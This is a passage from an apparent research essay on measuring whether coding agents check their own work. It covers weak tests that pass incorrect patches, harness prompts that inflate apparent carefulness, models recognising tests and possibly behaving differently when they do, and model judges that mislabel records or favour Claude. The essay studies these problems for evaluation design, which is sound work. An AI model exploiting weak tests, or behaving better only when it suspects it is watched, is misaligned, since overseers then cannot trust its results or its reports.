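All these calculations assume that the held-out tests label solutions correctly, and many published tests do not. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately incorrect patches and ran each one through the project's own tests. At least one patch passed in 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, or nearly 29 per cent. In R2E-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents, an incorrect patch passed in 4 of 16 tasks, with only one tried per task. These rates would be too high if some of the patches were actually correct, because the procedure counted every patch that passed as an incorrect one the tests had missed.

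Models seem to benefit from weak tests. Across 134 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the pass rate was about 14 points higher on tasks with weak tests than on others that people had rated as similarly difficult. Rajan gives a narrow 95 per cent confidence interval of 11.8 to 16.5 points, but the true uncertainty could be wider because all 134 entries attempted the same 49 tasks, and the result may partly reflect the peculiarities of those tasks.

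Tests can also reject correct work. Rajan cites an OpenAI review from February 2026 that found flawed tests in 59.4 per cent of failed tasks on SWE-bench Verified. That figure covers only failed tasks, so it is not comparable with the 29 per cent.

Flawed tests distort the detection rate in two ways. When the tests accept an incorrect solution, that solution drops out of the count of errors. The remaining errors are the ones that tests catch easily, and they are probably easier for the agent to catch too, so its detection rate looks better than it is. When the tests reject a correct solution, the agent counts as missing an error that does not exist.

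Suppose that 400 of 1,000 candidates are incorrect, and the tests reject all of them along with 30 of the 600 correct ones. If the agent wrongly flags 3 of those 30, a true detection rate of 61 per cent is measured as 57 per cent, and a rate of 51 per cent as 48 per cent. The measured difference shrinks from 10 points to about 9. This loss is tolerable, but it grows quickly for a strong model, whose correct solutions far outnumber its incorrect ones.

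Researchers can reduce both errors by running the held-out tests on a known correct solution and on several known incorrect ones before the experiment begins. A person should also read a sample of the solutions that the tests reject.

### Software that asks for the check

An agent's software can make it look more careful than it is by prompting it to check its work, as Terminus-2 may have done in the study by Luo and colleagues. Developers can also supply explicit goals. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reproduces advice to give the model success criteria to check its results against, and Anthropic's coding tool has a "/goal" command for this. The advice is sensible for getting good work, but an agent that checks its work because the software supplied a list has not shown that it would do so unprompted.

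During the experiment, the software running the agent should accept the first submission without comment. If that is impossible, researchers can count only the checks the agent made before the software prompted it to check. Repeating some runs with different software would show whether the results come from the model or the software.

### Agents that recognise a test

The condition without an announced review is meant to show what an agent does when it expects no check, but an agent that suspects an experiment may expect a check anyway. Recent models are good at spotting experiments. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models to tell real records of use from synthetic copies, Opus 5 identified the real ones with 95 per cent accuracy and Opus 4.7 with 72 per cent, according to results Anthropic published in July. Because the institute asked the models directly, these figures measure their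 ability to tell the difference, not how often they wonder about it while working.

Agents' suspicion that they are being tested may also affect their choices. In 43 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit records, judges connected internal signs of test awareness to something concrete the model did, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses these results and points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

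If the agent suspects a test in all four conditions, it may take equal care in each, and the researchers could mistake this for ownership. If the announcement itself arouses suspicion, it could create a difference between conditions that would not occur in ordinary work. An unusual sentence such as "Nobody will ever look at this" is especially risky.

Realistic material makes tests somewhat harder for agents to recognise. Opus 4.8 easily recognised fully simulated audit sessions, but Anthropic found that it had more trouble with sessions that continued real work by Anthropic employees in a working coding environment. A company could go further and run the experiment on its own agents' real everyday tasks, though the results would be noisier. If a colleague already reviews all of the agents' work, the company could mention this in a random half of the prompts and leave it out of the rest,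 so no agent would read anything false. Such tasks have no held-out tests, so reviewers who did not know which prompt the agent had received would need to count the faults.

### Judges that misread the record

Models usually label the records in such studies, because people cannot read thousands of them. If the model correctly labels 85 per cent of detected errors and 85 per cent of undetected ones, the measured difference between two conditions is 0.85 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.7 times the true one. A fall from 61 to 51 per cent then appears as a fall from 57.7 to 50.7 per cent, and the experiment needs about 790 incorrect candidates per condition to detect it, instead of 380. Judging by Luo and colleagues' labelling models, a 15 per cent error rate is realistic.

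A judge may be even worse at predicting what code will do. To repair the weak tasks in his audit, Rajan had a model write additional tests, and a judging model approved them for 10 of 11 tasks. He then ran eight of the approved tests, and six failed on the correct solution. One checked that a function decoded web text, but the function was meant to encode it. In a larger set, 65 of 105 generated tests failed on the correct solution. Running the tests immediately exposed mistakes that the judge had missed when it reasoned about what each test was supposed to do.

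Judges may also favour certain authors. Anthropic had models grade records of an agent's behaviour and told them that either Claude or another company's model had produced each one, though the same small Claude model had produced them all. Opus 4.7 gave up to 0.4 points more on a ten-point scale when told the author was Claude. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable preference, and Mythos 5.1 was again slightly lenient towards Claude. A bias of this size matters little when researchers compare conditions for a single agent, since it affects every condition equally, but it could distort a ranking of agents from different companies.

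Researchers can avoid many of these errors by using a judge only for what they can't read directly from the record. The record shows whether the agent ran a test and whether that test failed. For questions that do need a judge, such as whether a closing message disclosed a fault, researchers should remove the sentence about the review before the judge reads the record. Otherwise, that sentence could reveal which result the researchers expect and change how the judge labels the message.
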